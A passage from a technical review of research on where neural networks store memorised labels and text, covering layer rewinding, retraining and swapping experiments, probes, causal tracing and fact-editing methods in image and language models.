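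The third test was layer retraining. Maini and colleagues reset one layer of ResNet-9 to its starting weights, froze the others, and trained the reset layer on clean examples only. For most layers, including the last few, the retrained network again gave nearly all the noisy examples their false labels. The other layers must therefore have held enough information to reproduce those labels. Feldman and Zhang had already found similar evidence by retraining the last layer.

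Layers 4 and 5 were exceptions, but Maini and colleagues point out that a failure to recover the labels doesn't prove that a layer memorised them, because the reset layer may have found a different way to classify the clean examples. On MNIST, at one stage of retraining layer 5, the network gave over 70% of the noisy examples their false labels, but by the end it did so for less than 10%.

Retraining one layer at a time also can't rule out that several late layers store a memory together. If two late layers each hold enough information about an image, resetting one will leave the memory in place. To test the order in depth, researchers would have to reset all the late layers together and retrain them on clean data. Bai and colleagues did almost exactly this, but measured accuracy on new images and did not report how many false labels survived.

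Maini and colleagues also tested correctly labelled but atypical images, which are closer to the rare examples in the long-tail theory. They chose images that networks label correctly less than half the time when trained without them. They could reset any single layer, retrain it on typical images only, and still recover high accuracy on the atypical ones. The retrained layer is unlikely to have learned to predict all these labels from typical images, so the memory was probably spread more widely through the network than it was for false labels.

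### Memorisation in individual neurons

Maini and colleagues also tested units smaller than layers. For each of 1,000 noisy and 1,000 clean CIFAR-10 examples, they switched off one neuron or channel at a time until the network's answer changed. A channel is a group of neurons that detect the same feature across the image. At each step they chose the neuron or channel that mattered most to that example and least to the others. Changing the answer took 5.1 removals on average for noisy examples and 15.7 for clean ones. The critical neurons were scattered across layers in a similar way for both kinds of example.

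This does not mean that five neurons contain the whole memory. The features that a mislabelled cat shares with other cats still favour "cat", so a small disturbance may return the prediction to "cat". Many shared features support the label of a typical cat, so that label should be harder to change, even if both predictions depend on the same number of neurons.

The team then tried to control where memorisation happens. In *example-tied dropout*, some neurons are active for every image, while each image also has a small set of its own that is active only when the network trains on that image. After training, the researchers switch off all the image-specific neurons. Accuracy changed as follows:

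| Dataset | Clean training images | Noisy training images (false labels) | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.9% → 90.8% | 99.3% → 3.1% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
| MNIST | 100% → 99.2% | 100% → 0.1% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| SVHN | 99.9% → 95.8% | 99.6% → 1.4% | 89.5% → 89.6% |

The method made the network forget nearly all the false labels. It also made the network forget some examples that are useful according to the long-tail theory, since the clean images it could no longer classify were mostly unusual, ambiguous or wrongly labelled in the original dataset. The rise in test accuracy does not count against the necessity claim, because it combines the gain from forgetting false labels with any loss from forgetting rare, correct examples. The experiment also does not show where an ordinary network memorises, because the training method gave each image its own neurons from the start.

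### Why the rewinding experiments disagree

Stephenson and colleagues concluded from layer rewinding that memorisation happens mostly in late layers, while Maini and colleagues used the same technique to argue against this. Their experiments differed in several ways:

| | Stephenson and colleagues | Maini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN |
| Noise in the main results | 50% | 10% |
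| Networks rewound | VGG-16, AlexNet, ResNet-18 | ResNet-9, ResNet-50, vision transformer |
| Training | Up to 1,000 epochs at a low learning rate | 50 epochs, with a learning rate that peaked at epoch 10 |
| Regularisation | No weight decay, but dropout in VGG-16's linear layers | No special regularisation in the rewinding test |
| Main score after rewinding | Accuracy on test images | Accuracy on noisy training images, counting the false label as correct |

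The difference in scoring could be enough to explain the disagreement. For example, a network with one late layer rewound might classify new images almost as well as it ever did but still give 80% of the noisy examples their false labels. Researchers measuring test accuracy would conclude that rewinding had undone the damage from memorisation, while those measuring accuracy on the false labels would find most of the memory intact. Both can be right, because a network can store exceptions in a way that barely affects other images. The small addition models that Du and colleagues trained memorised wrong sums in this way.

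Stephenson and colleagues' own results also depend on which score is used. The pattern was reversed when they measured training accuracy after rewinding, with deeper layers reaching their final performance at earlier checkpoints than early layers did. If only the late layers held the false labels, one would expect training accuracy to depend on those layers' weights from late in training. However, this score combines clean and noisy images, so it can't separate lost accuracy on clean images from lost accuracy on noisy ones.

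The amount of noise probably matters too. Random labels for half of CIFAR-100's 50,000 training images carry about 25,000 × log₂ 100 ≈ 166,000 bits, while wrong labels for a tenth of CIFAR-10's 50,000 carry about 5,000 × log₂ 9 ≈ 16,000 bits. A network might be able to fit the smaller amount with minor changes to many layers, but might have to reorganise its late layers to fit the larger. Maini and colleagues repeated the rewinding and retraining tests at 5% and 20% noise and still found no consistent role for the last layers, but they did not run them at 50%.

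Training length could have a similar effect. On CIFAR data, 1,000 epochs in batches of 1,024 images take about 49,000 steps, compared with about 4,900 for 50 epochs in batches of 512. Late layers may reorganise only after long training. In the shorter runs, the learning rate also fell after epoch 10, so a layer's weights at epoch 25 may already have been close to their final values. Rewinding the layer to that epoch would then change little.

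Regularisation is a less obvious candidate. Stephenson and colleagues say they used none, but their description of VGG-16 includes dropout in the first two linear layers, and Arpit and colleagues had found that dropout was the most effective regulariser at hindering networks from fitting random labels. Dropout may have pushed memorisation out of the linear layers and into the convolutional layer just below them. This is speculative, but Becker and colleagues saw a similar shift when they penalised memorisation in the last of a network's 12 layers and it increased in layers 2 to 6.

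Network design alone is unlikely to be the explanation. Both teams tested ResNets, and Stephenson and colleagues still found that rewinding the last layers of ResNet-18 improved test accuracy.

A decisive experiment would train one network design on one dataset at both noise levels and for both lengths of time. Researchers would rewind each layer separately, then the late layers as a group, and each time measure accuracy on new images, on the false labels and on the true labels. If the late layers store the exceptions, rewinding them together should switch the network's predictions for noisy examples from the false labels to the true ones, while rewinding early layers should lower accuracy on clean and noisy examples alike. If the network still predicted the false labels while its accuracy on new images recovered, the disagreement would be mostly about scoring.

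### What remains readable after memorisation

Studies from 2025 and 2026 show that a division between general early layers and memorising late layers is too simple, though they use other methods and do not settle the rewinding question. In *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) trained networks on partly random labels until the networks fitted the labels or reached 500 epochs. They then built a simple classifier from each layer's representations of the training images, using the same corrupted labels.

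In nearly every case, the classifier built from at least one layer did better on new images than the network itself. One network of fully connected layers was trained on MNIST with random labels on 80% of the training images, which made about 72% of the labels wrong. It scored 34% on the test set, while classifiers built from its later layers scored over 80%. This is possible because the errors are spread evenly. Among images labelled "3", about 28% are threes and each other digit makes up about 8%, so a method that summarises the whole group can still pick out the true class.

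In many of these networks, classifiers built from the later layers also reproduced the false training labels almost perfectly. The late layers therefore held memorised labels and general features at the same time. Stephenson and colleagues had found that late layers separate true classes less well after memorisation, and these results suggest that much of the information is still there. (Ketha and Ramaswamy's review of earlier work describes the rewinding result the wrong way round, as a recovery after rewinding early layers. In the original, rewinding late layers restored accuracy.)

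A harder test is a network trained on entirely random labels. When Ketha and Ramaswamy supplied the true labels afterwards, a classifier based on the last hidden layer of such a network reached 95% accuracy on MNIST. On CIFAR-100, a layer of AlexNet gave only 4%, where guessing would give 1%. MNIST's digits are easy to tell apart even from raw pixels, so the 95% may show only that the network had not destroyed this information. Wei and colleagues describe a stricter standard for networks that fit random labels, "benign memorization", which requires the trained layers to separate the true classes better than they did before training. Some networks meet it when training includes randomly altered versions of each image.

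Becker and colleagues provide evidence closer to the usual view. They trained a vision transformer on ImageNet without their penalty. They had also given each image a random label, and they used a simple classifier after each layer to predict it. The classifier got almost none of the random labels right after the first layer, but its accuracy was high in later layers, so individual images were easier to identify from the later representations. However, the first layer contains a lot of detail about each image that a simple classifier may be unable to use. Like prediction depth, the result shows where information becomes easy to read.

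In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) changed the weights themselves. They measured how sensitive a network's output is to small changes in a layer's weights, averaged over many images. This average is high for changes that affect many images in the same way and close to zero for changes that matter for only one image. Hoping to remove memorised examples, they kept only the part of the layer's weights that lay along the most sensitive directions.

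The experiment used a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 plus 500 images of random noise with random labels. In the first layer, keeping about 45 directions left accuracy on real photographs near its maximum, while accuracy on the noise images fell from 100% to under 30%. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose and fell together, so no setting reduced one without reducing the other. This is the opposite of what we would expect if earlier layers generalised and later layers memorised. However, random noise looks nothing like a photograph, so the first layer may process it differently.

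Mislabelled photographs avoid this problem. With 10% of the labels changed, the separation in the first layer was only partial. There was also some separation in the third-to-last layer, but it weakened when the sensitivity measurement included noisy examples. The result therefore depends partly on knowing in advance which labels are clean. Bernstein and colleagues describe memorisation as "both diffuse and localizable" because changing a single layer can remove much of it, but its traces extend across the network.

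Image generators may be even harder to divide up in this way. According to *Finding DoRI* (2025), very different patterns of activity in a diffusion model can produce the same memorised picture, and this holds for every type of layer tested. Switching off the neurons that were active when the model copied a picture may therefore not prevent a different input from producing the same copy.

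## Layer experiments on fine-tuned language models

Bai and colleagues retrained the late layers of an image network together. Dankers and Titov ran a fuller version of this test on language models. They replaced every block of neighbouring layers, from a single layer to the whole model, and each time counted how many false labels the model still produced.

They used four pretrained models: BERT, OPT, Pythia and GPT-Neo. Each has 12 layers, which contain about 85 million weights in total. The team fine-tuned each model separately on 12 classification tasks, with between 2,500 and 16,000 training examples per task:

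| Group | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Language understanding | Does a word have the same meaning in two sentences (WiC)? Does one text follow from another (RTE)? Are two sentences paraphrases (MRPC)? Is a sentence grammatical (CoLA)? Is the answer to a question about a passage yes or no (BoolQ)? |
| Sentiment | Film reviews in two classes (SST-2) or five (SST-5); emotions in tweets (Emotion) |
| Hate speech | Types of hate speech in tweets (ImplicitHate); posts from a white supremacist forum (Stormfront) |
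| Topic | News topics (Reuters); types of question (TREC) |

Before fine-tuning, Dankers and Titov gave 15% of the training examples in each task a random wrong label. They then trained for 50 epochs, longer than the models needed, because they wanted to study memorisation rather than maximise accuracy. They froze the input embeddings so the models could not store anything there. They also trained a twin of each model from the same pretrained weights, with the same random seed but the original labels.

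### Four methods and a control test

*Layer retraining* works much as it did for Maini and colleagues, except that Dankers and Titov reset the chosen layers to their pretrained weights. They then trained those layers on clean examples for five epochs. For *layer swapping*, they copied the chosen layers from the twin. For both methods, they measured the share of noisy examples that lost their false label, scaled so that replacing all 12 layers counts as 100%.

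The swapped models got only 0.3% of clean examples wrong on average, so combining layers from two sources did not make them malfunction. Retraining was more disruptive. Dankers reports in her thesis that the retrained models misclassified 0.2% of the clean examples used for retraining and 7.6% of those held back. The original models had fitted nearly all of these examples, so they had probably memorised some correct labels as well, and retraining removed part of that memory.

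The other two methods do not change the model. *Forgetting gradients* show how much each layer's weights would have to change to raise the error on the noisy examples. This method assumes that the memory lies where the changes are largest. *Probes* are small classifiers that use a layer's representations to predict whether a training example is noisy. A probe doing much better at layer 5 than at layer 4 counts as evidence that layer 5 contributes to memorisation.

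To check the methods, Dankers and Titov forced memorisation into known layers. They fine-tuned a whole model on RTE while also training it on a second task with noisy labels. The second task could change only layers 1 and 2, layers 6 and 7, or layers 11 and 12. A method was right if the layer it ranked highest was one of the two. Random guessing would be right one time in six. Swapping and retraining were nearly always right, while gradients and probes were right just over 60% of the time. For Pythia, gradients were barely better than guessing.

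Dankers and Titov acknowledge that the control test is easier than the real problem. It confines memorisation to whole layers, which are the units that swapping and retraining replace, whereas several layers of an ordinary model may share a memory. As in the image experiments, a model that still gives a false label after a layer is replaced did not need that layer's memory of it, but losing the label does not prove that the layer held the memory.

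### Replacing the bottom and the top of a model

Replacing a single layer had little effect. For most combinations of model and task, even the most influential layer accounted for less than 15% of the memorisation. Dankers and Titov give detailed figures for OPT on two tasks, RTE and SST-2. The table shows how much of the memorisation disappeared, to the nearest 10%, when they replaced blocks at the bottom of the model (near the input) or at the top:

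| Layers replaced | RTE, swapping | RTE, retraining | SST-2, swapping | SST-2, retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 50% | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| 10–12 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1–6 | 80% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 7–12 | 30% | 0% | 40% | 30% |
| 1–9 | 100% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| 4–12 | 60% | 30% | 80% | 60% |

They had to replace the first 7 to 10 layers, counting from the input, to undo all of the memorisation. The rest of the model could supply almost everything that the top three layers contributed.

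Replacing the top half of the network gives the most direct evidence against the idea that lower layers generalise and upper layers memorise. When OPT's top six layers were replaced with those of its twin, which had never trained on a false label, the model still predicted about 70% of the false labels on RTE. The bottom six layers must therefore have changed the representations of these examples so much that the twin's upper layers assigned them to the wrong class. Retraining the top six layers on clean RTE examples also removed almost none of the false labels.

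The figures for the bottom half of the layers are harder to interpret, because later layers depend on the output of earlier ones. Dankers suggests in her thesis that lower layers may matter partly because they influence the higher ones, and not because they store more of the memorised information. The upper layers also contribute to memorisation, since swapping them undid 30% of it on RTE and 40% on SST-2.

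To compare all the tasks, Dankers and Titov calculated a centre of gravity, the average layer number weighted by each layer's importance. If every layer mattered equally, it would be 6.5. Most tasks scored slightly lower, so early layers mattered slightly more overall. The measure understates the differences because a layer's importance is an average over blocks of every size, including the whole model. For OPT with swapping, the published figures give about 5.9 for RTE and 6.1 for SST-2, even though the bottom half mattered far more than the top half on both tasks.

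Memorisation leaned most strongly towards early layers in the language-understanding tasks. This surprised Dankers and Titov, who cite earlier work on BERT that placed topic processing around layers 4 and 5 and inference around layer 11. If a model handles inference in later layers, one might expect it to memorise exceptions to inference there too.

The ranking of tasks by depth of memorisation was similar across the four models, with an average rank correlation of 0.85 between pairs of models for layer retraining. Swapping and retraining ranked the tasks almost identically, with a correlation of 0.97. Probe results correlated less strongly with those of the other two methods (0.55 and 0.58) and put more weight on deeper layers. In most cases, the probes' performance improved gradually from layer to layer.

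### How a noisy example changes class

Dankers and Titov used a *centroid analysis* to see what happens to noisy examples as they pass through a model. In the TREC task, for example, the model sorts questions by the kind of answer they need. A noisy example could be the question "Who painted the Sistine Chapel ceiling?" with the training label "location" instead of the correct label, "human".

At each layer, the analysis averages the representations of the "human" questions and, separately, those of the "location" questions to get two centroids. It then finds the point closest to the noisy question on the straight line through the centroids. The question's position is the distance from the "location" centroid to that point, divided by the distance between the two centroids, so it is 1 at the "human" centroid and 0 at the "location" centroid.

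In the first layer, the two classes largely overlap. By the last, they are fully separate, and the noisy questions lie with the class of their false label. In the layers between, the noisy questions move gradually from their true class to their false one. The painting question might be at 0.9 in layer 3, 0.7 in layer 6, 0.4 in layer 9 and 0.05 in layer 12 (these numbers are invented). Dankers and Titov record the *crossing*, the first layer at which the average noisy example is closer to the false class than to the true one. They also record the first layer at which the two classes no longer overlap, counting only the middle 75% of each.

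For TREC and Reuters, the classes separated in early layers and the noisy examples crossed in late ones, as expected if generalisation happens in earlier layers than memorisation. For RTE and WiC, the noisy examples crossed before the classes had separated, so memorisation was affecting the representations while the general classification was still forming.

The analysis reduces hundreds of dimensions to one, and Dankers and Titov present it as a visualisation, not a way to locate memories. As a check, they trained probes to predict either the original or the false label from each layer. The layer where the false label became clearly easier to predict correlated at 0.84 with the crossing.

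They also combined the centroid analysis with layer swapping. When OPT's bottom six layers came from the twin, the noisy examples stayed closer to their true class on all 12 tasks. When the top six came from the twin, this happened on only four: TREC, Reuters, Emotion and Stormfront. On the other eight, the bottom six layers had already moved the average noisy example too far.

With the bottom six layers replaced, the model's answers were correct again, but the original upper layers still moved some noisy examples slightly towards the false class. Dankers points out that this could matter for personal information, because editing a few layers might stop a model from revealing an address without removing it from the weights.

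### Deeper memorisation on tasks that generalise well

The differences between tasks follow a pattern. The better a model generalises on a task, the deeper in the model its memorisation tends to be. To measure generalisation, Dankers and Titov trained each model on a random half of a task's data, tested it on the other half, and repeated this 30 times. A task's score is the share of examples whose label gets a higher probability than random guessing would give it when the example is held out. The rank correlations between this score and two measures of depth were:

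| Measure of depth | All models | BERT | OPT | GPT-Neo | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| Centre of gravity | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.69 |

Replacing this score with validation accuracy gave similar results. The correlations are high, but the highest involve the crossing, which comes from the visualisation. The centre of gravity, which summarises the localisation methods, correlates less strongly. There are also only 12 tasks, and they differ in other ways. For example, four of the five language-understanding tasks involve comparing two texts, while the other groups mostly involve a single text.

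The pattern plausibly arises because a model that generalises well on news topics has a rule that covers most of the examples, and it can store a false label as a late correction to the rule's answer. A model that generalises poorly on RTE has no such rule and has to memorise many of the correct labels too, so it has no general answer to compute first and correct later when an example is noisy.

Two observations fit this account. Probes had trouble telling noisy examples from clean ones on the language-understanding tasks, which would make sense if the model had memorised both. Du and colleagues' small addition models, which generalised almost perfectly, switched to the memorised wrong digits mostly in their last layer. A stronger test would use one task and vary how well the model generalises, for instance by changing the amount of training data, to see whether the crossing moves.

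Dankers and Titov therefore neither confirm nor reject the view that generalisation comes first and memorisation second. In the later thesis, Dankers says that the tendency appears in comparisons between tasks but not within every task. The claim that networks in general follow this order across their layers fails on RTE and WiC. The results are still consistent with a weaker version, in which the order depends on how much of the task the model can do without memorising.

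### More classes and more layers

Tasks with late crossings also tended to have more than two classes, which alone could have produced the pattern. Dankers and Titov reduced the five multi-class tasks to their two most common classes and retrained the models. The crossings came 0.85 layers earlier on average, but the tasks kept much the same order and still differed clearly from the language-understanding tasks. The number of classes therefore explains only a small part of the difference.

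Dankers and Titov repeated the swapping test on a larger model, a version of OPT with 24 layers and 1.3 billion parameters, and the results only partly matched those for the four smaller models. Memorisation was again gradual, and the order of the tasks by centre of gravity was similar, with rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.87 with the smaller models. But the lowest layers mattered much less than before. When the team replaced only a few layers at a time, replacing the middle ones had the largest effect.

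In the thesis, Dankers suggests that where a model memorises depends on where fine-tuning changes it. She compared the representations of the same examples before and after fine-tuning. Relative to the other layers, the early layers were less affected in the larger OPT model than in the smaller one. In Pythia, fine-tuning had affected the earliest layers by far the most, and early layers also mattered more for memorisation than in any other model. One would expect this relationship, because a layer that fine-tuning has barely changed cannot hold much information about the noisy labels.

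It is unclear why Pythia changes so much near the input. Most transformers run the attention part of each layer before the MLP part, but Pythia runs the two in parallel, which shortens the path from output to input. Dankers suggests that this may let stronger training signals reach the early layers, but she did not test the idea.

These findings weaken the case that early layers matter more in language models generally. That claim describes four small models after one kind of training. If the same comparison showed that fine-tuning had mostly changed the upper half of an 80-layer model, the memorised labels would probably be in that half.

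### Averages and individual examples

All the results are averages over noisy examples, so they could look gradual even if each example changed abruptly. If each noisy example jumped to its false class at a single layer, with the jumps spread evenly over the 12 layers, the average would still change steadily. Replacing any one layer would then undo about 8% of the memorisation, less than the 15% that Dankers and Titov report for most cases. They list the lack of evidence on individual examples as a limitation, but take the failure of single-layer replacement as a preliminary sign that individual memories are also spread across layers.

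The detailed figures for OPT support them, at least on RTE. If every false label depended on one essential layer, the effects of replacing each of the 12 layers in turn would add up to about 100%. With layer retraining, each effect rounds to 0%, so each is below 5% and together they come to less than 60%. Therefore, no single layer can have been essential for at least 40% of the false labels.

A layer may also be too large a unit. It contains millions of weights, most of which probably have nothing to do with a given false label, so replacing the whole layer changes more than necessary. Flipped labels are also artificial. Maini and colleagues ran a test with atypical but correctly labelled images, but Dankers and Titov did not run an equivalent test on text.

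### Pretraining, design or task?

These results may differ from the image studies that found memorisation in late layers for several reasons, but the use of transformers is not enough to explain the difference. Maini and colleagues found no consistent role for the last layers in either ResNets or a vision transformer, so memorisation spread over many layers is not unique to transformers or to language. Design details may still matter, as the results for Pythia suggest.

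Differences in method probably explain some of the disagreement. In image networks, prediction depth pointed to late layers, while Maini and colleagues' layer replacements did not. Dankers and Titov used both kinds of method on the same models, and their probes also pointed to deeper layers than swapping and retraining did.

The task seems to matter too. If the pattern across the 12 language tasks extends to images, networks should memorise in later layers on the standard image datasets, where they generalise well, as language models do on TREC and Reuters. In the ResNet-50 that Maini and colleagues tested, the layers most important for memorisation were deeper on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, which is the harder dataset. This fits the pattern, but it compares only two datasets. The pattern also can't explain why image studies disagree about networks trained on similar pictures.

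Pretraining is the explanation with the least evidence for or against it. A network that starts from random weights has to build general features while it learns the task, which may occupy its early layers for much of training. A pretrained language model already has such features, so fine-tuning can use the early layers for other things. Tänzer and colleagues showed that pretraining changes when BERT memorises noisy labels, so it could plausibly also change where BERT memorises them. Dankers and Titov fine-tuned only pretrained models. Training the same 12-layer architectures from random weights on the same noisy datasets would separate the effect of pretraining from that of the task, at least for tasks that a model can learn from a few thousand examples.

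### Newer models and later views

Dankers and Titov fine-tuned each model for a single task by adding a new output layer, which developers now rarely do. Developers usually train a model on a mix of many tasks, teaching it to write the answer as text after a description of the task. Dankers expects lower layers to remain important in this training because the two procedures are otherwise similar, but thinks the mix could change how the depth of the important layers varies between tasks. The results from the 24-layer model are a reason for caution about whether lower layers will remain important.

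Dankers also doubts that the weights divide neatly into those that store exceptions and those that perform the task. Eichin and colleagues cite a 2026 overview by Dankers for the view that memorisation is distributed across a model and entangled with generalisation. In larger models, Eichin and colleagues also found evidence of verbatim memorisation mainly in lower layers, but they leave open whether these findings apply to noisy labels.

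## Tracing facts and passages in pretrained language models

Pretrained language models memorise many facts and passages that no researcher planted, such as the capital of Ireland and the wording of newsletter sign-up forms. Researchers have tried to find the layers responsible, with conflicting results. For facts alone, Dankers and Titov list studies that variously point to lower, middle or final layers.

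### Feed-forward layers as key-value stores

Each transformer layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part (the MLP). The feed-forward parts hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that they work as a memory. If x is the model's representation of the text so far, the output is

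FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V.

Each row of K is a key, and the matching row of V is its value. The function f turns negative numbers into zero. The better a key matches x, the more weight its value gets in the output.

Geva and colleagues examined a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They picked 160 of its 65,536 keys at random, found the 25 training passages that activated each key most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. In layers 1–9, the passages mostly shared surface features, such as ending in the word "substitutes". In layers 10–16, they more often shared a topic, such as television programmes.

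The values in the upper layers were also related to the next word. From layer 11 onward, a value's top token increasingly matched the token that followed the passage that most strongly activated its key. The match rate reached 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for random guessing.

Many passages share these patterns, so the experiment doesn't show that a key stores an individual training example. A typical input activated hundreds of keys in each layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from that of every value in the layer. A fact could therefore depend on a combination of many keys. Researchers still use the key-value reading, for example in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), and most of the searches for facts start from it.

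### Where does a model look up a fact?

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, studied GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the answer is "Seattle":

1. The first run is normal, and the researchers record the model's internal states.
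2. In the second run, they add random noise to the representation of "Space Needle", which usually makes the model fail.
3. In the third run, they keep the noise but restore one recorded state, at one layer and one position. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that state carried much of the necessary information.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only a feed-forward output at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring only an attention output recovered 1.6. Restoring states in the last layers at the final token of the prompt also had a strong effect, which is less surprising because the model gives its answer right after that token.

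A restored state includes everything the layers below it have contributed, so a peak at layer 15 doesn't mean that layer 15 holds the fact. Meng and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the feed-forward outputs at the subject token fixed at their values from the noisy run. Restoring states in the lowest layers no longer helped, which suggests that recall depends on the middle feed-forward layers. Meng and colleagues concluded that these layers look up properties of the subject and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

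Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, had found facts much closer to the output. They tested the 12-layer version of BERT on sentences with a blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is __". For each feed-forward neuron, they raised the activation in steps from zero to its normal value and added up the estimated effects on the probability of "Dublin". They kept the neurons that scored highly across several wordings of the same fact, which left about four per fact, mostly in the top layers. Switching these neurons off reduced the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31%.

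The two methods examined different positions in the sentence. Dai and colleagues measured neurons only at the blank, where the model produces its answer, so they could not detect anything the model retrieved while processing the word "Ireland". The corresponding position in GPT-2 XL is the end of the prompt, where the last layers also mattered most. The choice of position could explain much of the disagreement, although the models also differ, since BERT uses the words on both sides of a blank.

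The layers where a study locates knowledge can also depend on its scoring method. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) compared three ways of finding neurons for knowledge that combines images and text. One selected neurons mostly in early layers, another in middle-to-late layers, and the third almost entirely in the final layer. Suppressing the final-layer neurons affected the target knowledge less than suppressing the middle-to-late ones.

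Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, offer a way to combine these results. According to Dankers and Titov's summary, BERT and GPT-2 retrieve idioms and facts in early layers, and later layers increase the model's confidence. For example, an early layer might make "Dublin" the leading candidate with a probability of 30%, and a neuron near the output might raise this to 60%. Dai and colleagues' method would give the late neuron a high score, although the model had retrieved the word much earlier.

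### What a successful edit shows

Researchers often test a proposed location by editing it. Meng and colleagues developed a method called ROME, which changes one feed-forward weight matrix, W, so that the model places the Space Needle in Paris. They first average the layer's activations for "Space Needle" over several contexts to get a key, k. They then search for a value, v, that makes the model answer "Paris" when the layer outputs it. The new matrix is

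Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ,

where C describes how the layer's keys vary in ordinary text, and Λ is the correction needed to make the key k produce v. Using C limits the damage to other associations. In a test with 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Edits carried over to other wordings best at layer 18, close to the peak from causal tracing.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) casts doubt on whether this agreement counts as confirmation. The researchers found that how well an edit worked was unrelated to whether causal tracing had pointed to the edited layer. They also argue that a successful edit doesn't show that the chosen layer is the best place to make the change, or that the change has to happen there.

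This is partly because ROME searches for v until the layer's output makes the model produce "Paris". The edit can therefore succeed by overriding "Seattle", even if "Seattle" comes from another layer. Meng and colleagues suggested that any of the middle layers could store any fact. If so, an edit could work in many of them, and its success would not show which one the model had used.

The neurons that Dai and colleagues found have a related limitation. Switching them off left, on average, about 71% of the correct answer's original probability. They contribute to the answer, but the rest of the model can usually supply much of its probability.

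### One attention head and a distributed passage

*Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues, 2024) was the first detailed attempt to trace memorised passages. It studied GPT-Neo 125M, a 12-layer model trained on the Pile. Given the first 50 tokens of each of 13,450 training passages, the model continued 442 of them exactly for the next 50 tokens. The team compared these with 12,422 passages on which the model got at most the first 10 tokens of the continuation right.

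Stoehr and colleagues measured the gradients for each passage and found that they were more concentrated in the lower layers when the passage was memorised. One attention head near the input, head 2 in layer 1, stood out. It attended mainly to rare words, and the correlation between a token's frequency and the attention it received from this head was −0.97. The researchers suggest that a model may use a passage's rare words as a signature to look up the rest. In one passage, replacing the word "email" with a random token shortened the exact continuation by 45 tokens, although "email" came about 20 tokens before the continuation began.

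To check the location, they fine-tuned only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients. This removed more of the memorised text than fine-tuning all the weights and did less damage to other text. Fine-tuning a random 0.1% of weights did not work. The test shows that changing the high-gradient weights can disrupt recall, but Hase's objection to edits applies here too. Another method, which copied activations between runs, identified different components.

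Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, found that much of the text can still be recovered after this kind of removal. They tested models after applying either Stoehr's sparse fine-tuning or a method that trains the model to make a passage less likely. Given the original prompts, the models still completed 22% of the passages in full. That rose to 56% when they counted passages recovered by at least one of about 1,000 variants of each prompt, made by shifting its start or end or by replacing a word with a similar one. Fewer passages could be recovered after pruning neurons, but the pruned model often produced repetitive text.

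In their main experiments, Huang and colleagues created pairs of Pythia models by continuing training from the same checkpoint. The treatment model's data included new passages at controlled intervals, while the control model's data did not. Some of their most detailed results come from a 12-layer model with 160 million parameters:

- The control model correctly predicted about 25% of the tokens in the passages that the treatment model had memorised.
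- For the remaining tokens, copying internal states from the treatment model could make the control model produce one or two memorised tokens, but almost never four in a row.
- In most layers, when a copied state led to the right next token, the control model's own attention or feed-forward part could do the layer's work more than half of the time.

The control model had learned those parts from other text, so the treatment model recited the passages mostly by using general language abilities. The two models differed most in the feed-forward parts of layers 1 and 3 and the attention parts of layers 1 and 4. Lower layers therefore have a special role, but even there the control model's parts worked about 30% of the time.

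A further test replaced the model's states for tokens in the prompt with states from random text. Many later tokens of the memorised passage did not change, because they depended on nearby words in the continuation, as a closing bracket depends on an opening one. A model can therefore memorise the distinctive parts of a passage and generate the rest as it would any other text.

Huang and colleagues also found that better models memorised longer passages, and this held between earlier and later checkpoints of the same model. One would expect this if recitation depends on language ability, since a better model can fill more gaps.

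### Switching off late attention

Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, reached a conclusion much closer to "generalisation first, memorisation second". They studied six GPT-Neo and Pythia models with 1.3 to 12 billion parameters. They made every token attend only to itself in one layer at a time, so that layer could no longer move information between positions, but left the feed-forward part in place.

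In the 24-layer GPT-Neo model, doing this in the last quarter of the layers greatly reduced exact recall and barely affected benchmark scores. Doing it in the early layers removed nearly all recall but also made the model produce nonsense. The later layers had a similar role in the other models, but the effect on recall was smaller in larger ones. Menta and colleagues conclude that attention in deep layers is mainly responsible for memorisation, while early layers support general ability.

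The experiment only weakly supports the first part of that conclusion. When an early layer fails, the error passes through all the later layers and may grow, as the paper's mathematical analysis indicates. The model then loses memorised passages along with its other abilities, so the test cannot show whether the early layer had stored any. Late interventions do less general damage, but a single wrong token ends exact recall, so the model may still retain most of a passage. Menta and colleagues did not try altered prompts, which had recovered many supposedly removed passages in tests by Huang and colleagues.

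### Guessed and recalled text

Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, tried to reconcile these findings by dividing memorised passages into two kinds. They call a passage *guessed* if its opening largely determines the continuation, often through repetition or a template, and *recalled* otherwise.

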